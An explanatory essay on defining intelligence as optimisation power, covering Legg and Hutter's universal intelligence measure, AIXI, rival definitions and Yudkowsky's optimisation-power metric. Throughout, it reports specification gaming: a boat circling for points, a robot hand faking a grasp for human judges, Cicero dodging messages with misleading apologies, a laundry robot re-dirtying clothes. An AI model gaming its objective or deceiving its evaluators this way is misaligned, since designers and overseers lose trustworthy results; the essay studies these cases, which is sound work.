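# Intelligence as optimisation power, and whether strong optimisers reach goals by unintended means

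## What are optimisers, objectives and unintended means?

An optimiser is a process or system that pushes outcomes towards those that rank higher in some ordering. A chess program is an optimiser and, more loosely, so is natural selection. Some AI researchers define intelligence as the power to optimise well across many situations. Some also argue that a machine with much of this power may reach its objective by routes that its designers neither foresaw nor wanted. A boat in a video game has become a standard small example.

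OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program that the company trained to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with a good race. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. This was more than it could have scored by completing the course normally.

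In this game, the agent is the program that chooses what to do, and an action is one of its choices, such as steering left. The environment is everything the agent acts on but cannot change at will: the water, the rival boats, the targets, and also the counter that adds up the points. An outcome is how things turn out, which here means a whole run of the game.

A preference ordering ranks outcomes from better to worse but doesn't show how much better one is than another, which matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a boat can either take a safe route and finish last or try a shortcut that gives it an even chance of winning or sinking. Ranking winning above finishing last, and finishing last above sinking, doesn't settle which route to take. A utility function does, because it gives each outcome a number. If winning is worth 10, finishing last 6 and sinking 0, the shortcut is worth 5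 on average and the safe route 6. If finishing last is worth only 3, the shortcut becomes the better bet, even though the ranking is the same. For this reason, Yudkowsky (2008), a prominent writer on AI risk, calls for a utility function and not just a ranking in the essay *Optimization* when an observer wants to judge choices under uncertainty.

Reward is a number that the agent receives from the environment as it acts. An agent is usually judged by its total reward over time, often with later rewards discounted a little. For the boat, the reward was the game's score, which was the specified objective because it was what the researchers gave the system. The intended objective was a fast finish, which they hoped the score would capture. The two objectives may well rank most runs of the game the same way, but the lagoon run ranks at the top by score and near the bottom by the intended objective.

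A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the intended objective. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) lists several that are common in machine learning, including user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation, benchmark scores for competence at a task, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) for working code. Designers use proxies because the real aim is often too hard to write down, or achieved too rarely for a system to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising incidents from AI research, gives the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom and returning to the surface. Beginners almost never win, so an agent rewarded only for winning would learn almost nothing. Researchers commonly train agents on the game's score instead, which goes up when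 they kill monsters, collect gold and descend levels. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and repeatedly killed monsters.

The loophole came from the scoring rule and the environment together, so a designer who checks only the rule can miss it. Giving a boat points for hitting targets along a track is a reasonable way to encourage it to follow the track, as long as each target stays down once hit. Dharna and colleagues point out that a slightly different layout, or a track without a lagoon, would probably not have produced the circling.

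### Four cases of optimisation

A chess program is a simple example of an optimiser. The 2016 version of Stockfish, then the world-champion program, rated a position by adding up features that human experts had chosen, such as the value of the pieces, the safety of the king and the structure of the pawns, each multiplied by a weight. It searched many turns ahead, assumed that the opponent would always choose the reply worst for Stockfish, and picked the move with the best result on that assumption. It could skip any line that was provably worse than one it had already found, and it searched 70 million positions a second (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The program's objective ranks a win above a draw and a draw above a loss. Its rating of positions is a proxy for that objective, since a lead in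 pieces tends to go with winning but doesn't guarantee it. Yudkowsky draws a practical test for optimisation from chess. Someone playing Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, would find it much easier to predict that the machine would win than to predict its moves. When knowing a process's goal helps this much with prediction, it is useful to describe the process as optimising.

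Natural selection has no plan or foresight. Organisms copy their genes with occasional random changes, and changes that lead to more surviving copies become more common. Because their survival isn't random, these changes accumulate over a very long time into structures, such as a working rabbit, that random shuffling would practically never produce. Which variants spread implicitly defines an ordering, though sometimes no consistent ordering exists. Gene variant A can displace B, and B can displace C, while C displaces A, so a population can go round that loop without moving up any ordering. Yudkowsky declines to call this optimisation, which seems right, because without an ordering there is no standard for judging how well the process does.

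In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. AlphaZero, the game-playing program that Silver and colleagues built at DeepMind, was given only the rules and began by making random moves. It played against itself and received +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the parameters of its neural network (the numbers that determine the network's behaviour) to improve its predictions of results and make the moves favoured by its search more likely. The reward depended only on the result of the game. If the designers had rewarded AlphaZero for capturing pieces, it might have learned to capture them even when doing so lost the game.

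Strictly, the optimiser in this story is the training procedure, which searches among possible parameter settings. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) reserves the word for systems that search internally for whatever scores high on an objective they explicitly represent. Learning algorithms and planning programs such as chess engines qualify. A bottle cap doesn't, however well it keeps water in, because its designer did the searching. On this narrower definition, a trained network may or may not be an optimiser, and we can't tell which from its good results alone.

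A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, is trained in two stages. Developers first run an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet, through a neural network and adjust it to give higher probability to the word or word fragment that comes next. The objective is accurate prediction, so a true answer scores no higher than a false one if the text contains the false one. The second stage is training on rewards, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. For mathematics and programming, the grader can be software that checks the result. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) examined several openly available models trained on checkable problems like these. Some had also learned from a reward model, a second network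 that scores answers on a wider range of tasks. Both kinds of grader are only proxies, because a program can pass its tests and still be wrong, and a reward model can give high marks to an answer that no careful reader would.

### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

An unintended means is a way of meeting the specified objective that the designers did not have in mind. Many of these are what people hope for from a capable machine. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, show a chess position in which White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened Black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing on that side of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first rank and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side, a slow plan that eases the pressure and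 gives Black time to respond. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage. AlphaZero also gives up pieces early for gains that arrive much later, a habit that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), in *AlphaZero*, describe as counterintuitive. The designers did not plan any of these moves, but they welcome them because they wanted AlphaZero to win.

A robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Stacking is fairly hard, so the agent flipped the red block over, which left the bottom face on top and earned the reward. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives this as one of many examples of agents meeting the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. The loophole can also lie in human judgement or in a simulator's physics. In another of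 the paper's cases, people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it had grasped an object, and the agent learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it. A simulated robot that was meant to walk exploited a flaw in the simulated physics by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

The Lego agent and AlphaZero both found high-scoring strategies that people had not thought of, but their scores differed in how well they matched what the designers wanted. Krakovna and colleagues place such solutions on a spectrum and concede that there is no objective way to tell the good ones from the bad. The judgement also depends on the purpose of the exercise. A researcher who only wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find reward may be pleased with the flipped block, while someone who needs blocks stacked won't be.

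Some cases are hard to classify as gaming or not. Cicero, a program from Meta, played Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and often betray them. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that when a plan was likely to annoy another player, Cicero would send that player nothing. Quite often it opened the next round by apologising for not having seen a message in time, and the player would often let the matter go. This is a rather good way to win at Diplomacy, but it shows that matching messages to plans was not enough to keep the program honest. Whether it counts as gaming depends on how much honesty the designers had in mind, which they may not have decided beforehand.

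The word "unintended" can obscure the difference between surprising actions and undesired ones. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming a specification if it scores highly and the developers or users did not intend it. Read literally, that definition would include AlphaZero's queen move. Elsewhere they write of "undesired" actions, which is the reading that fits their tests. Surprising actions are not necessarily failures, so it would not by itself be bad news if stronger systems surprised people more often.

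Writers also use "reward hacking" in different senses. Rogero, and Dharna and colleagues, use it to mean much the same thing as specification gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that some authors reserve it for exploits that occur during reinforcement learning, while the reward is still shaping the system. Others also apply it to a finished model that games a test after training. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) emphasises attacks on the scoring mechanism itself, such as the software that runs the tests. Specification gaming is the safer general term, because it applies whenever the exploit happens and whether or not there is a reward signal.

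It is hard to say how capable an agent like the boat is, because it scored more points than people did but was hopeless at racing. A definition of intelligence as the power to achieve goals has to specify which goals and environments count, and one question is whether such a definition can work. Another is whether more of that power leads to more unwelcome means. Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to think it does, which is that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Some researchers build a much more general argument on that possibility, and recent experiments with language models have started to test it. But greater skill might equally go into doing what the designers meant, as it did when AlphaZero played chess, where the objective matched what they wanted.

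## Can intelligence be defined as the ability to achieve goals?

Whether the CoastRunners agent was intelligent depends on what the word means. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists about 70 definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Lewis Terman, who developed the Stanford-Binet IQ test, defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking. The psychologist Edwin Boring defined it as whatever intelligence tests measure. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, defined it as the ability to solve hard problems.

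Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, found that three features kept recurring in other people's definitions of intelligence. Intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to how well the agent succeeds at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent can adapt to different goals and environments. They combined these features into their own definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of ...".

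Not every definition in the catalogue fits. Terman's mentions no goal, and one from the psychologist Louis Thurstone is about holding back an instinctive response. Legg and Hutter answer that reasoning, planning and learning help an agent to succeed, so a definition in terms of success already covers them. They therefore define intelligence by its results and not by any list of faculties, so a machine that got the results without anything like human thought would qualify as intelligent.

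### From a sentence to a formula

Legg and Hutter (2007) turn this definition into a numerical measure in *Universal Intelligence*. In their model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one example, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and it wins a dollar when it is right. With fair coins it should always guess one, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps count of the results will eventually do better than one that doesn't.

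They use reward because it is the simplest way to give an agent a goal. A general definition can't assume that every machine understands language. A trainer can't explain a trick to a dog in words, but can give it treats for the right behaviour until it works out what the trick is.

Adding up rewards over time is less straightforward. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every round, while another experiments for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the experimenter leads by 936 to 900. Choosing a fixed discount on later rewards would mean choosing between the agents in advance. Legg and Hutter avoid this choice by allowing only environments where the total reward is at most 1, so that each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time. An agent's value in an environment,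 V, is then its expected total reward there.

The definition refers to a wide range of environments, and Legg and Hutter take the widest range they think reasonable, which is every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, which requires a measure of simplicity.

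The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short loop will print it. A trillion random bits almost certainly have a complexity of about a trillion, because they have no pattern that a shorter program could use. An environment's complexity is roughly the length of the shortest program that describes its rules. These lengths depend on the machine that runs the programs (in effect, the programming language), which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.

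The formula for universal intelligence is then:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

π is the agent, μ is an environment, and Σ is the sum over all computable environments that keep reward within the cap. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit of complexity, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

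The weighting is a form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. When an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. An agent that expects 10 will be wrong in some environments, but these are mostly complicated and carry little weight.

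A complex environment need not be difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricately structured environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because the agent must guess which environment it is in, and Occam's razor applies to that guess.

The formula gives sensible rankings for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the chess computer, also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher. This fits the aim of measuring general ability, but it also means that a machine can beat the world chess champion and still score low.

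### AIXI, the highest scorer

Hutter had earlier described an ideal agent, AIXI, that gets the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment, giving higher probability to simpler ones and to those that fit what it has seen so far. It then calculates the reward from every possible course of action in each environment, and takes the action with the highest average reward, weighted by those probabilities.

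AIXI scores highest because its starting probabilities are the same as the weights in the formula, so it maximises the sum that defines universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from the mathematics of AIXI, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence.

Nobody can build AIXI. Finding the shortest program for something requires ruling out all the shorter ones, but some of those run for ever, and there is no general way to tell which. Even if K were computable, working through all possible futures would take far too much computation.

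The agent with the best average can also do worse than others in some environments. Legg and Hutter describe a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". He hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. Any intelligent player will be saying yes by the thirteenth note, but the man shoots the player for saying yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. The formula averages over environments so that this kind of luck counts for little.

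### How the choice of machine changes the ranking

In a simple example, two agents are scored in only two environments, a guessing game and a maze. On one reference machine, the shortest program for the guessing game takes 2 bits and the shortest for the maze takes 5, so the weights are 1/4 and 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer, but the arithmetic would work the same way.) Agent A earns 0.9 in the guessing game and 0.2 in the maze, so its total is 0.9/4 + 0.2/32, or 0.231. Agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0, for a total of 0.181. On another machine, with convenient instructions for describing mazes, the code lengths are reversed and B scores higher.

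| | Reward in guessing game | Reward in maze | Total if the game takes 2 bits and the maze 5 | Total if the game takes 5 bits and the maze 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.231 | 0.078 |
| Agent B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.181 | 0.269 |

The agents behave as before, but B is now more than three times as intelligent as A. Programming languages differ in the same way. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that a reference machine resembling Lisp, which makes lists easy to handle, would favour agents that are good at list problems, while one resembling Prolog, a language for logical rules, would favour agents that are good at logic.

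For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. When the task is only to predict a sequence, a few extra bits lead to at most a few extra mistakes. But a few bits can change a weight a lot. In the example, a shift of 3 bits multiplied one weight by eight and divided the other by eight. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could depend on the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple.

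Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that in the worst case the choice of reference machine has as large an effect as it could. They start with any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish, and an environment that seems normal until the agent breaks the rule, then never gives reward again. They construct a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program, so an AIXI built on that machine starts out almost certain that it is in this environment. Following the rule can never provide evidence against this belief, and AIXI expects the only informative experiment, breaking the rule, to end all reward. If it puts the probability at 99 per cent and total reward is at most 1, it expects at most about 0.01 on average from breaking the rule, so it will obey as long as it expects more than that from obeying. In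 a task of predicting a series of bits, a rule that gets only every third bit right would be good enough to keep AIXI following it, although tossing a coin would do better.

So an AIXI built on the wrong reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum. Conversely, for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. The paper calls its results "entirely negative", even though Hutter, who co-wrote it, devised AIXI and helped devise the measure.

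These machines are contrived, and an obvious defence is to insist on a natural one, but nobody has managed to define "natural". One proposal, to accept only machines that are easy to translate into one another, could still admit the bad machine in the 99 per cent example. That machine needs only 7 extra bits to run any program written for an ordinary one. Translating in the other direction takes little more than a description of the foolish rule, which is short if the rule is to do nothing. The proposal also leaves open which machine to start from. Markus Müller, a physicist, tried to identify natural machines by how easily they simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable answer.

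To compare agents without weighting environments, we might call one agent more intelligent than another only when it does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter show that no agent meets this standard against another across all computable environments, because whenever two agents act differently, some environment rewards one and punishes the other. So to say that one system is more intelligent than another, we need to specify the tasks and how much each one counts.

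The same point underlies an older objection by Bruce Edmonds, who argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, by which all methods do equally well when averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter replied that they weight problems unevenly. This is a good reply, but it means that the ranking depends entirely on the weights, which come from the reference machine.

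### Turning the formula into a test

Because K is uncomputable, so is an agent's exact score. Even approximations can require a lot of computation. In the C-Test, an earlier test that uses a computable variant of K, the test-taker gives the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j. According to Legg and Veness, working out the complexity of a single 15-symbol program for this test meant running more than two trillion programs.

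Legg and Veness avoided having to calculate K by generating environments at random. If the bits of a program are chosen by coin toss, each extra bit makes that program half as likely to come up, so simple environments get more weight. They used a minimal programming language with eight symbols and added an instruction for producing random symbols. They threw out programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, and ran each remaining one a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

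Most agents faced 10,000 sampled programs. In runs of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order the researchers expected. An agent that tracked only the average reward of each action did better than chance, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning did better still, and a computable approximation to AIXI came first. The AIXI approximation scored higher when it was allowed to search more. In shorter runs it no longer came first, apparently because it takes a long time to learn its complicated model of the world.

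Changing details of the language, such as the number of symbols available to each program, made no qualitative difference to the results. This is somewhat reassuring after the theorems about bad machines. But all of these were variants of one simple machine, and the agents were simple learners whose order was not really in doubt, so the experiment is little help in comparing, say, a person with a language model. Legg and Veness mention a related test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than basic Q-learning. Its environments had only a few states and followed random patterns, which algorithms handle well and people don't. People would presumably do better if the reference machine resembled the real world, with three-dimensional space and some physics. Legg and Veness considered this, but such a machine would be far harder to build, and its designer would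 have to decide which parts of reality to include.

### Reward, cost and the edge of the agent

The formula reduces every goal to reward and leaves out the purpose behind the reward. The boat's circling in the lagoon counts as a success because V is the reward the agent receives, and the sum doesn't include the intended objective. A high score means that an agent is good at getting reward in many environments, whether or not those rewards match what its designers wanted.

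Legg and Hutter saw a related difficulty. Rewards aren't built into the universe. A reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and something has to do the interpreting. If the agent controlled that process, a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward for ever, which they compare to a person taking drugs. They say a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, and that they include this system in the environment only for simplicity.

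Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, counts this sort of behaviour against any definition based on reward. A robot that earns reward by washing dirty clothes might dirty the clean ones so that it could wash them again. Chen argues that such disregard for everything except reward is not what we ordinarily mean by intelligence. That may be right about the word, though whether intelligence includes judging one's own goals is disputed. But calling the robot "capable" instead of "intelligent" would not change what it does. Legg and Hutter's notion is useful for asking what powerful optimisers will do because it separates skill at reaching a goal from the merit of the goal.

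Chen also objects that definitions based on reward favour greedy agents, which take what they can at each step, over those that plan ahead, but this doesn't hold against Legg and Hutter's definition. They describe an environment like a playground slide, where resting at the bottom earns a small reward and climbing earns none. Sliding down in the next round earns sixteen times what resting would have earned in that round. A greedy agent never climbs, so it gets less total reward than one that plans ahead.

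Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) argue in *Open Ended Intelligence* that giving an agent a goal already defines a problem for it, whereas general intelligence starts with finding or forming the problems. Babies, for instance, begin to talk before anything they say is clear. Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals does leave out this first step. Weinbaum and Veitas instead define intelligence as the process by which agents and their goals take shape, but they give no way to measure it and accept that nobody can ever state the idea clearly.

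Another complaint is that the formula ignores how much computation an agent uses. An agent could score well by looking up answers in a gigantic table. Leike and Hutter prove that a finite table listing the right moves for enough steps can score arbitrarily close to AIXI. Many definitions in the catalogue exclude this by making efficiency part of intelligence, and some researchers measure how efficiently a system optimises. Legg and Hutter reply that we don't usually judge intelligence by efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

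Their reply seems right if the concern is what a system can bring about, since a wasteful machine that reaches its goal has still reached it. But anyone building a real system has limited resources and must use shortcuts, and we can't learn from the theory of AIXI which shortcuts real systems will use or how those will fail.

AIXI is also modelled as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but is never inside the game. Nothing that happens in the environment can alter AIXI's program, but a real machine is part of the world it acts on, and events there can damage or rewrite it.

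The simplest fix is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, as products of the same world. Wyeth and Hutter show that this can fail even in an easy case, where the environment just returns the agent's last action as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of the pattern. They had to choose those sequences adversarially, and the agent might never produce them, so they don't know whether the failure would occur in practice. They also found a technical correction to the probabilities that prevents the failure whenever the environment has no randomness.

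More elaborate repairs do better. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes ideal agents that learn about themselves as part of the universe, and proves that such agents can predict one another consistently. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. An agent that treats itself as separate from the world will defect even against an exact copy of itself. One that treats its own choice as evidence about what its copy will choose can cooperate, and so earn more. These agents still need unlimited computing power, but the work suggests that intelligence can be defined as the ability to achieve goals without AIXI's assumption that the agent is separate from the world.

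### Rival definitions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Enough built-in knowledge or training data can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task, so we learn little about a system from its skill alone. Chollet therefore asks how much a system learns from a given amount of prior knowledge and practice. Suppose two programs play chess equally well, but one needed a hundred games to learn and the other ten million. Chollet would call the faster learner more intelligent. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, slow learning lowers an agent's score only through the reward it misses while it learns, and has no effect on the score if all the practice took place beforehand.

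Chen objects that children learn many things faster than adults do, so on Chollet's view people would become less intelligent as they grow up. Legg and Hutter had found the same problem with an older definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". They concluded that the answer depends on how much time is allowed for the task, since an adult does better at first but a child may do better eventually. A machine's present skill is probably the better guide to what it will do to a world it already knows well, while its efficiency in learning is probably the better guide to how it will cope with something new.

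Pei Wang, another AI researcher, defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen reports that this was the most popular of nine definitions in a 2018 survey of researchers and engineers by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, with 56 per cent of respondents agreeing. Because the definition requires scarcity, AIXI, which has unlimited computing power, would not qualify however well it performed. Legg and Hutter find it odd to deny that such an extremely powerful machine is intelligent. Chen objects that adaptation is too broad a criterion, since some viruses infect several host species and tardigrades survive freezing, but few people would call either intelligent.

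A different approach is to list abilities and test each one. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use a standard psychological theory of human abilities to divide this into ten parts, including general knowledge, mathematics, working memory and speed, each worth a tenth of the total score. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27 per cent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored a little under 60. Much stronger models have come out since. The separate scores were more informative than the total, since GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored close to zero for storing new long-term memories.

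This is much easier to apply than a sum over all computable environments, but it takes people as the standard, and its equal weights are a convention. Tests designed for people may also mislead when given to machines. Legg and Hutter had warned that a program made up of routines for IQ questions might do well on IQ tests and be nearly useless at anything else.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. They reject a single scale of intelligence because there are a great many goals and environments, and no neutral way to count or weigh them. One model might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, but another, about equally plausible, would always give a very different figure. Human intelligence looks general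 partly because we test it on things people do. We can't detect electric fields in water, and nearly all our plans would fail in the deep sea.

They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman strengths alongside mistakes that few people would make. If so, neither one absurd error nor one brilliant result is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence. They argue from examples rather than theorems, but Leike and Hutter's results support them by showing that a scale meant to rank all agents depends on an arbitrary choice.

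Comparisons between systems can still be meaningful. If one system does better than another on almost every test people have thought of, no plausible weighting of those tests will reverse the order. The difficulty arises when each system does better on many of the tests, and when people make claims about systems supposedly capable enough to exceed humans at everything.

### Prediction as a yardstick

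Chen compares six definitions by four criteria taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: closeness to the ordinary concept, exactness, usefulness to science, and simplicity. Chen judges the ability to predict to be the best of the six. It is fairly easy to test, and it helps to explain how an agent achieves anything, since an agent that can't foresee the effects of its actions might as well act at random.

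Prediction alone isn't enough, however. Two people may both foresee rain, but only one may take an umbrella. A weather-forecasting system predicts well but doesn't act on its predictions. Chen therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict accurately and to benefit from one's predictions. This definition reintroduces goals, because what counts as a benefit depends on the agent's goals. AIXI has a similar structure. One part predicts what the environment will do, using a method Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s, and another part uses those predictions to choose actions.

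The idea of measuring machines by prediction alone is older than today's language models. In 1999 Matt Mahoney proposed replacing the Turing test, where a machine must pass for a person in conversation, with a test of how much a program can compress text. Compression and prediction are mathematically equivalent, so a program that predicts text well can store it in fewer bits. When Legg and Hutter wrote in 2007, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits for each character of English, while people, with their knowledge of the world, needed about 1.

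Language-model developers usually report this measure as perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. At 1 bit per character the perplexity is 2, as in a coin toss, and at 1.5 bits it is about 2.8. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Perplexity is an attractive measure because it is a single continuous number, and nobody has to decide how to weigh different tasks, such as chess and laundry, against each other.

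Still, someone has to choose the text, and a model's record on computer code need not match its record on medical notes or conversation. The choice of text therefore affects the result, somewhat as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's formula. Legg and Hutter were also unsure that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose AI. A young child knows a good deal about how to get by in the world but would be poor at compressing an encyclopaedia.

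Perplexity also doesn't measure how well a model acts. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text, so its ability to achieve goals could increase while its perplexity stayed the same.

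## Can optimisation power be measured?

Bits per character measure how well a program predicts text. In *Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring action in bits too, by how small a target a system hits among all possible outcomes. *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), published six weeks later, covers more of the idea's complications.

The calculation starts with the possible outcomes, in the order the system prefers them. The next step is to find the chance that an outcome at least as good as the one achieved would have come about anyway. The score is the base-two logarithm of that chance's reciprocal:

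OP(x) = log₂(1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x))

P is the baseline distribution, the probabilities we assume would hold without the optimiser. Suppose there are eight equally likely outcomes. A system that achieves the best one scores 3 bits, because only one outcome in eight is that good and 8 is 2³. The second-best outcome scores 2 bits and the worst scores zero. A result that only one random try in a million would match scores 19.9 bits.

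Most real designs hit far smaller targets than that. A Toyota Corolla contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost none of their possible arrangements would be a vehicle. Logarithms keep such numbers manageable and let us add scores for independent tasks. If a system hits a target covering a quarter of the possibilities in one task (2 bits) and an eighth in another (3 bits), the combined target covers 1/32 of the combined possibilities (5 bits).

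The formula counts every outcome at least as good as the one achieved, because an exact outcome can be improbable without any optimisation. Thirty coin tosses always produce a sequence that had about a one-in-a-billion chance, but this is impressive only if someone wanted that sequence beforehand. The score therefore depends on how we rank outcomes. The circling boat in CoastRunners would score well if we ranked runs of the game by points, but close to zero if we ranked them by how well the boat raced.

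### Choosing the baseline

A lock has 10,000 possible codes. If the baseline is a person who tries one code at random, opening the lock is a one-in-10,000 result and scores 13.3 bits. But many owners never change the factory code, so the baseline could instead be a person who tries that code half the time and a random code otherwise. If the factory code still works on this lock, about half of tries succeed and opening it scores only 1 bit. If the owner has changed the code, about one try in 20,000 succeeds and opening the lock scores 14.3 bits.

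The burglar might do exactly the same thing each time. The score changes from 13.3 bits to 1 bit only because we change our assumption about what would have happened without the burglar. Taken literally, "without the burglar" means nobody would have touched the lock, so its chance of opening would have been zero and the burglar's score would be infinite.

Both figures are correct: 13.3 is the burglar's score relative to blind guessing, and 1 is the score relative to guessing by someone who knows about factory codes. Yudkowsky notes that people often make the second kind of comparison without realising it. A solution that seems obvious to us also seems likely, so we give little credit for finding it, even if a chimpanzee never would. He thought this was one reason people in 2008 said AI had made no progress. They were measuring machines from a human starting point, and the machines often fell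 below it.

Luck also affects the score, since a burglar who happens to guess the code on the first try gets the full 13.3 bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) deals with this by averaging the score over all the outcomes an action might have. A locksmith who always succeeds still scores 13.3 bits, but a single random guess scores only about 0.001, because it scores 13.3 one time in 10,000 and zero otherwise.

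We can list the possible codes for a lock, but it is harder to construct a baseline for a friend driving us to the airport through a city we don't know. As with Deep Blue, we can predict the result but not the moves, so the friend looks like an optimiser. The natural baseline is a car that turns at random at each junction. We don't believe our friend would drive like that, so to use this baseline we have to leave the friend's competence out of our model of the world while keeping the roads, the car and the airport. That requires already knowing which part of the world is the optimiser. The measure can therefore confirm a suspicion that something is optimising, but it is not much use for finding optimisers.

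Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, found a related problem in 2012. A complete description of an outcome includes whether the optimiser exists in it. To say that a machine brought about the second-best of eight outcomes, we have to treat a world that contains the machine and one that doesn't as the same outcome. A powerful machine may have changed a great deal along the way, so someone has to decide which differences to ignore.

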